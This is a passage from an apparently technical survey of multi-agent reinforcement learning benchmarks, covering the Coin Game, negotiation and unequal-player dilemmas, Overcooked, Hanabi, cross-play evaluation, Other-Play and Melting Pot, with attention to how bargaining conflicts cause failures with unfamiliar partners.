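Besides matrix games, researchers test learning agents in gridworlds and in games about dividing items. In a gridworld, agents walk around a small board, and cooperating takes a series of moves rather than the single move it takes in a matrix game. Some changes to the rules of these games have added a conflict over the terms of cooperation, and others have removed one.

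### The Coin Game

The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced, is a gridworld version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A red player and a blue player move around a grid, often three by three, where red and blue coins appear at random. A player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points.

A player earns 1 for picking up a coin of either colour, but when it takes its partner's coin, the partner loses 2. Taking the partner's coin is therefore as tempting as taking one's own, though it lowers the pair's total by 1 instead of raising it by 1. Two players who grab every coin they can reach average zero, because for every two coins a player picks up, its partner also picks up about two, and the player loses 2 from one of those. If both take only their own colour, each earns 1 for every coin it picks up.

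In their working draft, Stastny and colleagues cite the Coin Game as an environment with a single cooperative outcome, in which each player collects only its own coins. Strictly speaking, other arrangements are also Pareto-optimal, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, blue could let red take some of the blue coins. But blue would be 3 points worse off for every point red gained this way, and since the game is symmetric, no impartial rule would favour red. Agents trained with LOLA or amTFT typically kept cooperating in the Coin Game when paired with agents from other training runs.

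The game also has weaknesses unrelated to bargaining. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) studied opponent shaping, a family of methods, starting with LOLA, in which an agent tries to steer how its partner learns. The paper found that an experienced agent could pick up the coins before a new partner reached them, so the partner never learned to play. An agent without memory did about as well as the paper's own method, SHAPER, which has memory, because the positions on the board often reveal who has just taken what.

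An agent can also earn a high reward in the Coin Game without cooperating. Paired with an ordinary learner, SHAPER earned 4.63 points per episode while its partner lost 3.35. An older method, M-FOS, earned 3.13 while its partner earned 2.27. M-FOS and its partner together earned more than four times as much as SHAPER and its partner, but a ranking by the agent's own reward would put SHAPER first.

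### Adding a second idea of fairness

Stastny and colleagues turned the Coin Game into a bargaining problem by changing the coins. In their asymmetric version, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear together. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it at the same time, and only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can collect it. The total payoff is highest if the players always collect the Cooperation coin, but this benefits one of them more than the other. A rule that also accounts for inequality would let the less favoured player sometimes take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

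The game is still a social dilemma, but the players can now disagree about what counts as defection. When the less favoured player takes a Disagreement coin, a partner that follows the inequity-averse rule should treat this as compensation, while one that follows the total-payoff rule should treat it as cheating.

The table shows how amTFT agents scored in cross-play. Some agents accepted one of the two rules, and others could switch between the two. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible under at least one of the rules.

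| Row player accepts ↓ / Column player accepts → | Total payoff | Inequity-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two of these pairings combine an agent that accepts only total payoff with one that accepts only the inequity-averse rule. One scores 0.12 and the other 0.92, probably because the Cooperation coin favours the row player. In the pairing that scores 0.12, the column player takes Disagreement coins as compensation and the row player punishes it. Stastny and colleagues did observe amTFT agents punishing moves that served an impartial rule. In the reverse pairing, the row player would let its partner take compensation, but the partner never does, so neither player has a reason to punish the other.

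In Bach or Stravinsky, the same two rules scored zero whichever player used which, because players get nothing unless they make the same choice. In the coin-collecting version, however, a disagreement is harmful only if the players' claims are incompatible. Developers who choose rules that favour their own side would produce the pairing that scores 0.12. A benchmark that averaged the two mismatched pairings would give 0.52, which is far from either pairing's score.

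The improvement also depends on which player accepts both rules. When the row player does, the score against an inequity-averse partner rises from 0.12 to 0.91. When the column player does, the score against a total-payoff partner rises only to 0.69, perhaps because the column player sometimes starts with the inequity-averse rule and is punished before it switches.

The modified game differs from the original in other ways, such as requiring agents to arrive at a coin together, so comparing the two games can't isolate the effect of bargaining. The comparison within the table is cleaner because only the rules differ. Even there, not all losses come from disagreement about fairness. Separately trained agents that both followed the total-payoff rule scored 0.82, less than the harmless mismatch.

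The LOLA runs in this game are much weaker evidence. Nearly all of them ended close to the egalitarian outcome, so to compare different rules, Stastny and colleagues labelled the runs slightly closer to the total-payoff outcome as utilitarian. They acknowledge that the difference was small and that pairs with different labels did not fail much more often than pairs with the same label. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins. The evidence that conflicting rules cause failure in this gridworld therefore comes from amTFT, whose designers choose the rules explicitly.

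### Taking the bargaining out of a negotiation

Researchers changed the Negotiation Game in the opposite direction. In the original game, two agents divide several types of items. The item quantities and each agent's values for the items are random, and each agent knows only its own values. The agents take turns proposing a division, and both get nothing if they have not agreed by the final turn. This makes the game a bargaining problem with private information. In the working draft, Stastny and colleagues point out that Kris Cao and colleagues, who trained agents on this game in 2018, did not test separately trained agents against each other.

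Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, used a modified version to test a new opponent-shaping method. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average prospects at that point. Write A₁(t) and A₂(t) for the two agents' advantages at step t. Ordinary training makes actions with a high A₁(t) more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

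A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] A₂(t)

where γ discounts by time and β sets the weight of the new term. The sum in brackets is positive if the interaction has gone well for the first agent so far. In that case, actions that benefit the partner become more likely, and if the interaction has gone badly, they become less likely. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agents played much like tit-for-tat.

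Duque and colleagues made three changes to the negotiation. They made the values public, because their method uses estimates of the partner's payoffs and would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners. They replaced the exchange of offers with one simultaneous proposal per negotiation, although the agents play many negotiations in a row and can see the previous proposals. And they made every negotiation produce a reward. For each item, an agent proposes a number p between 0 and 5. If the item is worth v to the agent, and the partner proposes q, the agent receives

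p × v / max(5, p + q)

In the experiments, every item was worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other.

The paper defines a cooperator as an agent that proposes 5 for items it values more and 1 for the rest, and a defector as one that always proposes 5. If half of the items favour each agent, the formula gives these average rewards per item:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2.17, 2.17 | 1.33, 2.33 |
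| **Defect** | 2.33, 1.33 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with very little bargaining left. If each agent gets all the items it values more than its partner does, both average 2.5. An agent that took every item would average 3, a gain of 0.5, while its partner would get 0, a loss of 2.5. Under all four welfare functions discussed earlier, the best outcome is 2.5 each. One agent may do better in a single negotiation because it happens to be the one that values more of the items highly, but this evens out over a long series.

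The choice of values matters here as much as the three rule changes. If one agent had valued every item at 5 and the other had valued every item at 1, giving each item to the agent that valued it more would have left the second agent with nothing, while equal payoffs would have required giving the second agent five sixths of everything. The agents could then have reasonably disagreed about the right division. Even so, they could not have failed as badly as in the original game, because conflicting proposals split an item instead of ending the negotiation. In the version that Duque and colleagues tested, two defectors still get 60% of the best equal payoff.

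The results are roughly as expected for a repeated dilemma. Agents trained with PPO, a standard learning method, proposed high numbers for every item and did badly with each other. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always defected. Each figure comes from pairing agents from ten training runs of one method with agents from ten runs of another, so familiarity with a partner does not explain the agents' success. However, training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues used the version of each agent that had the highest return during training.

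Duque and colleagues correctly present the modified game as a social dilemma. But a reader who saw only that a method had achieved record results in a "Negotiation Game" could easily conclude that the method had learned to negotiate.

### Dilemmas between unequal players

Designers can also add a conflict over fairness to a social dilemma by making the players unequal. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects methods that encourage cooperation by penalising unequal rewards. One such method, inequity aversion, subtracts from an agent's reward α times the amount by which it is behind the others and β times the amount by which it is ahead.

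They illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the column player has a previous conviction and serves five extra years in every case:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **D** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both players cooperate, the column player is 5 behind. If it defects instead, it gains 1 and is only 2 behind, so inequity aversion raises its benefit of defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. If the row player defects instead, its lead widens from 5 to 8, so inequity aversion lowers its benefit from 1 to 1 − 3β.

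Demir and colleagues tested this in Harvest, a gridworld where ten agents collect apples. The apples grow back only if the agents leave some nearby, and the agents can zap each other out of the game for 25 steps. Five agents earned a reward of 0.5 per apple, and the other five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the others collected the remaining apples. With a related method that aims for equal rewards, both groups zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward agents to narrow the gap.

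To address this, they measure each agent's reward on its own scale, from the lowest to the highest it has had so far, before comparing agents. In the prisoners' example, mutual cooperation then gives both players 0.67, and defecting creates a gap between their rewards instead of closing one. They also let the designer give some agents a stronger fairness penalty than others, and had agents estimate each other's rewards from local information. The revised methods removed the difference in how often the two groups in Harvest were out of the game, and led to faster cooperation in two unequal versions of the Coin Game.

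The welfare function partly determines whether the older methods reward the "wrong" behaviour. In one of the unequal coin games, a high-reward agent earns 1.5 per coin and a low-reward agent earns 0.5. The high-reward agent loses 3 when its partner takes a coin of its colour, while the low-reward agent loses 1. Demir and colleagues count collecting only one's own colour as cooperation. When both agents do this, each pair of coins, one of each colour, gives the high-reward agent 1.5 and the low-reward agent 0.5.

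The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules select the same outcome. Under the total-payoff rule, however, it doesn't matter which agent takes the low-reward agent's coin. If the high-reward agent takes it, that agent gains 1.5 and its partner loses 1, which adds 0.5 to the total, as much as if the partner had taken it. Under the worst-off rule, the low-reward agent takes one in five of its partner's coins, which gives each agent 0.6, so by that standard some of what the study counts as defection is fair compensation.

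The unequal coin game thus has some bargaining structure, although only one outcome is scored as cooperative. Measuring rewards on each agent's own scale still involves choosing a rule. It resembles Kalai-Smorodinsky, which also compares each player's gain with the most that player could get. The failures in Harvest are harder to defend, since an agent that stops collecting apples doesn't even benefit itself. But all the agents in a game learned together with the same method, so we can't tell from the experiments what would happen if an agent from a developer who used the new scale met one from a developer who preferred equal rewards.

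### Unfamiliar partners in ordinary dilemmas

The cross-play failures so far came from games with bargaining, but they can also occur in a social dilemma. Khan and colleagues tested three opponent-shaping methods in a gridworld Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then fire a beam at each other to play a round. The coins an agent holds determine its chances of each move, so one cooperate coin and three defect coins mean a 25% chance of cooperating. The agents had trained only with ordinary learners. When they met each other, they could adapt only through memory, if they had any. These are the row agent's average rewards:

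| Row agent ↓ / Partner → | SHAPER | Good Shepherd | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAPER** | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| **Good Shepherd** | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| **M-FOS** | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

SHAPER and M-FOS each earned about 16 when paired with agents trained by the same method, but 7.32 and 5.08 when paired with each other. Good Shepherd, the method without memory, earned nothing when paired with itself and 20.23 with SHAPER. None of these methods contains a fairness rule. The low scores may reflect incompatible habits, or each agent may have been trying to exploit the other as it had exploited ordinary learners. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

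Results still depended heavily on the game in a larger tournament. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DUOS, an agent whose learning rule is itself learned. DUOS played against other methods in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game, none of which is an asymmetric bargaining problem. Advantage Alignment was left out because all six attempts to reproduce its published result in the Prisoner's Dilemma failed.

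DUOS had the best average score across the games and came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperated in 93.4% of rounds with copies of itself, but against an ordinary learner it ended up cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3 per round in this version, but no pairing of two different methods gave both players an average above 2.6, partly because the averages include the early rounds, when agents were still learning.

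Chicken and Stag Hunt make a useful comparison. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, for 4 each, but a player who hunts hare is safe if the other can't be trusted. The players have no reason to disagree about which equilibrium is best. In Chicken, going straight while the other player swerves pays 4 and leaves the other with 1. Both swerving pays 3 each, and both going straight pays nothing. Chicken is a bargaining problem, since each player prefers a different one of its two Pareto-optimal equilibria in pure strategies. These are the average rewards per round of the seven methods that played both games, leaving out self-play:

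| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.56 | 2.76 |
| Ordinary learner | 1.64 | 1.53 | 3.34 |
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1.52 | 3.42 |
| LOLA, with a model of its opponent | 1.96 | 1.49 | 3.55 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 1.35 | 3.58 |
| POLA, with a model of its opponent | 1.79 | 1.34 | 3.60 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.34 | 3.67 |

The ranking in Stag Hunt is the exact reverse of the ranking in Chicken. This pattern may not hold generally, because some of the differences in Chicken are tiny and the rankings depend on which agents are compared. When Lee and colleagues left out SHAPER, DUOS moved up to first in Chicken, so the reversal was no longer exact. DUOS also played both games with a rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But M-FOS came first in Stag Hunt and last in Chicken with or without SHAPER.

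The individual pairings in Chicken suggest why. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained against ordinary learners, which gave way, and they still earned about 3.9 per round against them. When they played each other, neither gave way, and they earned 0.26 and 0.06. The game is symmetric, so no impartial rule supports either player in insisting on going straight. This was therefore a bargaining failure without any normative disagreement.

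## Overcooked and Hanabi: what a failure with unfamiliar partners shows

Two agents may fail together because their goals differ, or only because their ways of acting are incompatible. Differing goals can't be the cause in games where all players share one reward, since no player can gain at another's expense. Cross-play comes from research on such games, which has found several causes of failure with unfamiliar partners.

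### Levers and a cross-play matrix

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "zero-shot coordination" in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They asked which training method several developers should agree on if their agents must later cooperate without having practised together. The older field of ad hoc teamwork also studies agents that join unfamiliar teams, but these agents can usually learn about their teammates during play.

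In their first example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both earn 1 point if they pull the same one. If the levers are indistinguishable, the strangers can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If one lever instead pays only 0.9, it becomes a focal point because its payoff makes it stand out. Both strangers should pull it, since guessing among the other nine earns 0.11 on average. Agents trained in self-play never choose it. Each pair settles on one of the levers worth 1, and pairs from different runs usually settle on different ones.

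Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a smaller game of the same kind. Both players receive the number in the cell:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose three training runs produce three pairs of agents, and the pairs from runs 1 and 2 always play A while the pair from run 3 always plays B. To fill in a cross-play matrix, the researcher takes the first player from the run in the row and the second player from the run in the column:

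| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| **Run 2** | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| **Run 3** | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 2. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores, which average −0.67, although no pair scored near that. That average hides two groups of agents that do perfectly within their group and fail completely outside it.

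Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the reward that the two policies earn together. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In the game above, φ either swaps A and B or leaves them alone. A pair that always plays A averages 0, because half of the time it scores 2 and the other half it scores −2. A pair that always plays C scores 1 either way, so every run learns C, and every cell of the cross-play matrix is 1.

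### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. A player can use a turn to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Agents trained together give these hints extra meanings. One agent had learned to use a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

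Swapping the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each player during training. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The base method was SAD, a strong Hanabi algorithm, and some agents also had to predict which of their own cards were playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
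| SAD with prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods perform almost identically in self-play. The prediction task helped slightly more than Other-Play, although it makes no use of symmetry. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Other-Play also left some codes intact. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

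Cross-play was meant as an inexpensive substitute for testing agents with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with one trained in ordinary self-play. But the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. A good score with such partners is evidently a poor predictor of how an agent will do with people. Even so, testing agents with partners that differ only in their seed remains common, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also uses this test.

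Forkel and colleagues found that one training setting can produce or remove most of the gap between self-play and cross-play. PPO usually includes a small bonus for keeping choices random. When they raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 and had the trained agents always take their most likely action, the cross-play score in two-player Hanabi rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score stayed at about 24.5. With three players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28. A large gap may therefore reflect a poorly chosen setting more than the game's difficulty.

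### Unfamiliar situations and incompatible codes

Two toy games separate two causes of failure. In the first, from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which it is. The pair scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, or give up 3 points to show Bob the pet. In self-play, the pair agrees on a code for the light and scores 10. If Alice and Bob come from training runs with opposite codes, they score −10. Showing the pet scores 7 with any sensible partner.

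*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that no code is necessary. Alice now presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell the pet from whether the number is odd or even. Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed in cross-play, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

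Gessler and colleagues suspected that the failures in Overcooked were of this second kind. Micah Carroll and colleagues adapted Overcooked from a video game in 2019, and it became one of the most popular tests of coordination with strangers. Two cooks in a gridworld kitchen put onions in a pot, fetch plates and deliver soup, and both are rewarded for each delivery. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the five standard kitchen layouts all have a single fixed recipe, so a cook only has to work out where its partner will go.

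To test their suspicion, Gessler and colleagues trained ten PPO agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play that began from a wider range of situations. For the second group, they let all the agents play with one another, saved every tenth state of the game, and started later training episodes from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with itself, and for no longer than those in the first group.

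| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, cross-play improved greatly and pairs no longer failed completely. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most of the gap came from situations the agents had never encountered, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

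The evidence supports the first conclusion, with some qualifications. The gap nearly vanished in Forced Coordination, but 71 points remained in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit. The remaining gaps partly reflect better self-play, since cross-play in Coordination Ring came close to the original self-play score. The saved states also came from games among the same agents that later played together, so each agent had practised in the kinds of situations its partners would create. The shared pool of states might also have led the agents to similar strategies, in which case part of the improvement came from more compatible conventions.

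The size of the gap also varies between studies. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on the same layouts. In Forced Coordination, their agents scored 200 in self-play, almost the same as Gessler and colleagues' agents, but only 10 in cross-play, where Gessler and colleagues' agents scored 138. Kang and colleagues raised their cross-play score to 160 by training an agent with partners that were penalised for entering certain states and so had to find other ways to do the job. These partners expose an agent to new situations and new conventions at once, so the improvement doesn't show which the agent had lacked.

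### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked that requires more than familiarity with the kitchen. Cooks see only what is near them, and the game picks one of several recipes at random. Starting positions can also be random. In the new layouts, only one cook can see which recipe to make and must find a way to tell the other.

The layouts come in three types, each with a simple and a larger version. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can give up points to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the feedback, so the uninformed cook must infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. The scores below are for the simple versions, with self-play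 first and cross-play second, and can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | Added states | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 121, −3 |
| Demo Cook | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 |

In the first two layouts, wider experience helped only a little. Agents trained in self-play had invented codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that meant nothing to unfamiliar partners. Other-Play removed some of these codes but gave the agents little to replace them with. In Simple Demo Cook, however, adding states cut the gap from 138 to 54, about as large a reduction as in the old Counter Circuit, so this layout still tests familiarity to a considerable extent.

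A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign either, because both scores may be low. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of partners at different stages of learning, had a gap of only 25 in the simple Test-Time Protocol layout, but its agents scored just 35 in self-play and 6 in cross-play.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) measured whether one agent's private information helps predict what its teammate does. It did in one of the five original Overcooked layouts and in nine of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts, so the redesign had the intended effect. However, agents with memory did not reliably outscore agents without it in any of the 11. Agents need memory to work out a code during play, but these agents played with the partners they had trained with and could use codes they already shared.

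Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, returned to the simple Demo Cook layout, where Other-Play scored 116.8 in cross-play, compared with the earlier 47. They attribute the improvement to showing each agent the kitchen centred on that agent instead of on a fixed map, which made it harder to form conventions about particular places. Shuffling the ingredients, as Gessler and colleagues had done, could not remove those conventions. With the new view, even ordinary PPO reached 104.2, and its difference from Other-Play is within the margin of error.

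Their own method, MATE, reached 132.2. It adds a signal to Other-Play that shows each agent what its partner is paying attention to, and it trains both to focus on relevant objects. The signal matters most in their Card Alignment Game, where two agents must privately pick the same card out of five. Other-Play agents matched only as often as chance, even in self-play, because they had no preferred card and no information about each other. MATE agents gradually settled on a card together and matched 82% of the time with unfamiliar partners.

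### Controls for a cross-play gap

These experiments suggest that a benchmark should include a way to find out why a pair failed. Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes: poor training, policies that fail in unfamiliar situations, and incompatible conventions. In games without a shared reward, conflicting preferences are another possible cause.

| Possible cause | Useful control |
|---|---|
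| Poor training | Vary the training settings and check self-play scores |
| Unfamiliar situations | Start training from a wider range of states |
| Incompatible conventions | Shuffle interchangeable labels during training |
| Conflicting preferences | Make both players' payoffs equal in every outcome |

The controls can miss things, as the conventions about places in Demo Cook show, but they narrow down the explanation. The LOLA experiments lack a control version of Bach or Stravinsky with equal payoffs, which would make the game pure coordination.

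### Why better coordination doesn't settle a conflict

Other-Play assumes that all players want to maximise the same number, J. In pure coordination games that number is obvious, and Stastny and colleagues note that such games need no welfare function. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, a developer has to choose a welfare function before training can start.

Swapping the two concerts would change the rewards under either the total-payoff or the worst-off rule, so the swap isn't a symmetry and Other-Play has nothing to randomize over. It becomes ordinary self-play and learns to choose whichever concert the rule favours. Agents trained on different rules therefore still fail to meet, although neither has adopted an arbitrary convention.

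Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than using it too, and that no other arrangement in which neither gains by switching methods gives a higher reward. The proof assumes that the developers share a reward. Developers with different interests may each prefer a training method that leads to their own favourite outcome, so they would have to bargain over the method.

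Forming a convention during play doesn't avoid the problem either. MATE agents can follow each other's attention because both earn the same reward whichever card they choose. If one agent earned 2 points for a green match and 1 for any other, while its partner earned 2 for a purple match and 1 for any other, each would have a reason to keep looking at the card worth more to it and wait for the other to give in.

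## Melting Pot and the Concordia Contest: cooperation with held-out partners

Melting Pot and the Concordia Contest are large benchmarks that test agents with unfamiliar partners in games where the players' interests differ. Melting Pot uses small neural networks in gridworlds, and the Concordia Contest used language model agents in text-based games. Some of the games have a bargaining structure, so the benchmarks seem to combine the two conditions under which LOLA and amTFT failed. How fully they combine them depends on how the partners behave and which outcomes earn a high score.

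### Residents and visitors

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Either way, they must get along with human drivers and with cars from other companies.

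Each Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate (the game itself, including its map, objects and rules) with a background population of bots that the designers trained in advance and held back. Developers can train their own agents, the focal population, on the substrate for as long as they like, but these agents don't meet the bots until the test. Focal agents are called residents if they outnumber the bots, and the scenario then usually tests whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. When the bots outnumber them, they are called visitors, and the scenario often tests whether they can pick up the local conventions.

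The designers train a bot by rewarding a particular behaviour, or build one by joining several trained behaviours with a short script. One bot, for example, cleans a river only when other players are cleaning it. The designers can therefore make many tests from a single game with little effort. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

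The main score is the average reward of the m focal players:

score = (1/m) × (sum of the focal players' rewards)

The bots' rewards do not count toward the score, which the researchers rescale so that the worst agent they ran gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter", which trained on that same scenario to maximise its own reward. The top score therefore usually goes to the agent that earns the most reward for itself with one particular set of bots.

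Agapiou and colleagues chose this measure because it is easy to interpret and works across the whole suite. The total reward of all players would not work across the suite, because it is always zero in a purely competitive game. They suggest the bots' average reward and how equally the bots share rewards as secondary measures.

### Which substrates contain bargaining

Leibo and colleagues group the substrates by whether the players' interests mostly conflict or mostly align. This puts Bach or Stravinsky in the same group as pure coordination, because players want to match in both games. The table instead sorts some of the substrates by what the players have to agree on.

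| Structure | Substrates |
|---|---|
| Shared interests | Pure Coordination, Stag Hunt, Collaborative Cooking (a version of Overcooked) |
| Dilemma with one obvious cooperative outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins, Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Open |
| Rival agreements | Bach or Stravinsky, Chicken, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Open |
| Pure competition | Running with Scissors, Capture the Flag |

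The 2021 paper includes a checklist, offered as a rough guide, that comes close to picking out the third group. It marks "stubbornness" as relevant to four of the 21 original substrates: Bach or Stravinsky, Allelopathic Harvest and two Territory games.

Clean Up is typical of the dilemmas. Seven players earn 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and a player has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Everyone would rather eat while someone else cleans. Since apples grow best with two players cleaning at a time, the group also has to settle who those two will be. The players are interchangeable, though, so taking turns is an obvious solution.

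Allelopathic Harvest has no such solution. Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, initially split equally between red, green and blue. Eight players earn 2 points for a red berry, the other eight earn 2 for a green berry, and all other berries earn them 1. Players can change the colour of unripe berries. If b plants have the same colour, each unripe berry among them ripens with probability 0.000005b per step. That colour yields roughly 0.000005b² berries per step if players eat them soon after they ripen, so a field of a single colour is by far the most productive.

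These are the approximate rewards per 1,000 steps for each group of eight, assuming that the groups share a single-coloured crop equally and otherwise eat their favourite colour first:

| Field | Red fans | Green fans |
|---|---|---|
| All red | 606 | 303 |
| All green | 303 | 606 |
| Half red, half green | 303 | 303 |
| Starting mix | 168 | 168 |

Compared with an all-red field, a divided field halves the red fans' reward and gives the green fans no more. Both groups therefore have good reason to agree on one colour, but they prefer different ones. The red fans could compensate the green fans for an all-red field by leaving them two thirds of the berries, which would give each group a reward of about 404, but the rules would not enforce that deal. The game also contains a social dilemma, since each player would rather eat than plant.

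The Territory games show how a map can remove bargaining. Players earn rewards by claiming sections of wall, and they can also attack each other. In Territory: Rooms, each player starts in a separate room, which makes one division of the walls a focal point. In Territory: Open, players start together in an open space away from the walls, and no division stands out. In Territory: Inside Out, the layout changes every episode, and Agapiou and colleagues remark that this changes the players' negotiation problem.

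### What a visitor has to do

In one Allelopathic Harvest scenario, four visitors who prefer red join twelve bots that plant green, and Agapiou and colleagues say the visitors must "acquiesce". In another, fourteen focal players are residents and should punish two bots that plant against the established convention. The correct behaviour therefore depends on who has the majority, and neither scenario involves agreeing on a colour.

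The two-player version of Bach or Stravinsky has a wider range of partners. It uses the symmetric payoffs, (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, and the players meet many times. Its eight scenarios pair the focal agent with four kinds of bot. The payoffs below are the most the focal agent can expect per meeting, and what its partner then gets:

| Bot's behaviour | Scenarios | Best response | Focal agent | Bot |
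|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks its own favourite | 2 | Give way | 2 | 3 |
| Always picks the focal agent's favourite | 2 | Pick own favourite | 3 | 2 |
| Copies the focal agent's last choice | 2 | Pick own favourite | 3 | 2 |
| Takes turns | 2 | Take the same turns | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under this score, an agent that rigidly follows the fair solution does worse than one that always insists on its own favourite. An agent that found the best response every time would average 2.63. One that always insisted on its own favourite would average 1.88, because it gets nothing from stubborn bots but does well with bots that follow its lead. One that switched concert after every meeting would average at most 1.15. Two such agents that started in step would split the gains equally, but a switching agent would never match a bot that copies the agent's previous choice.

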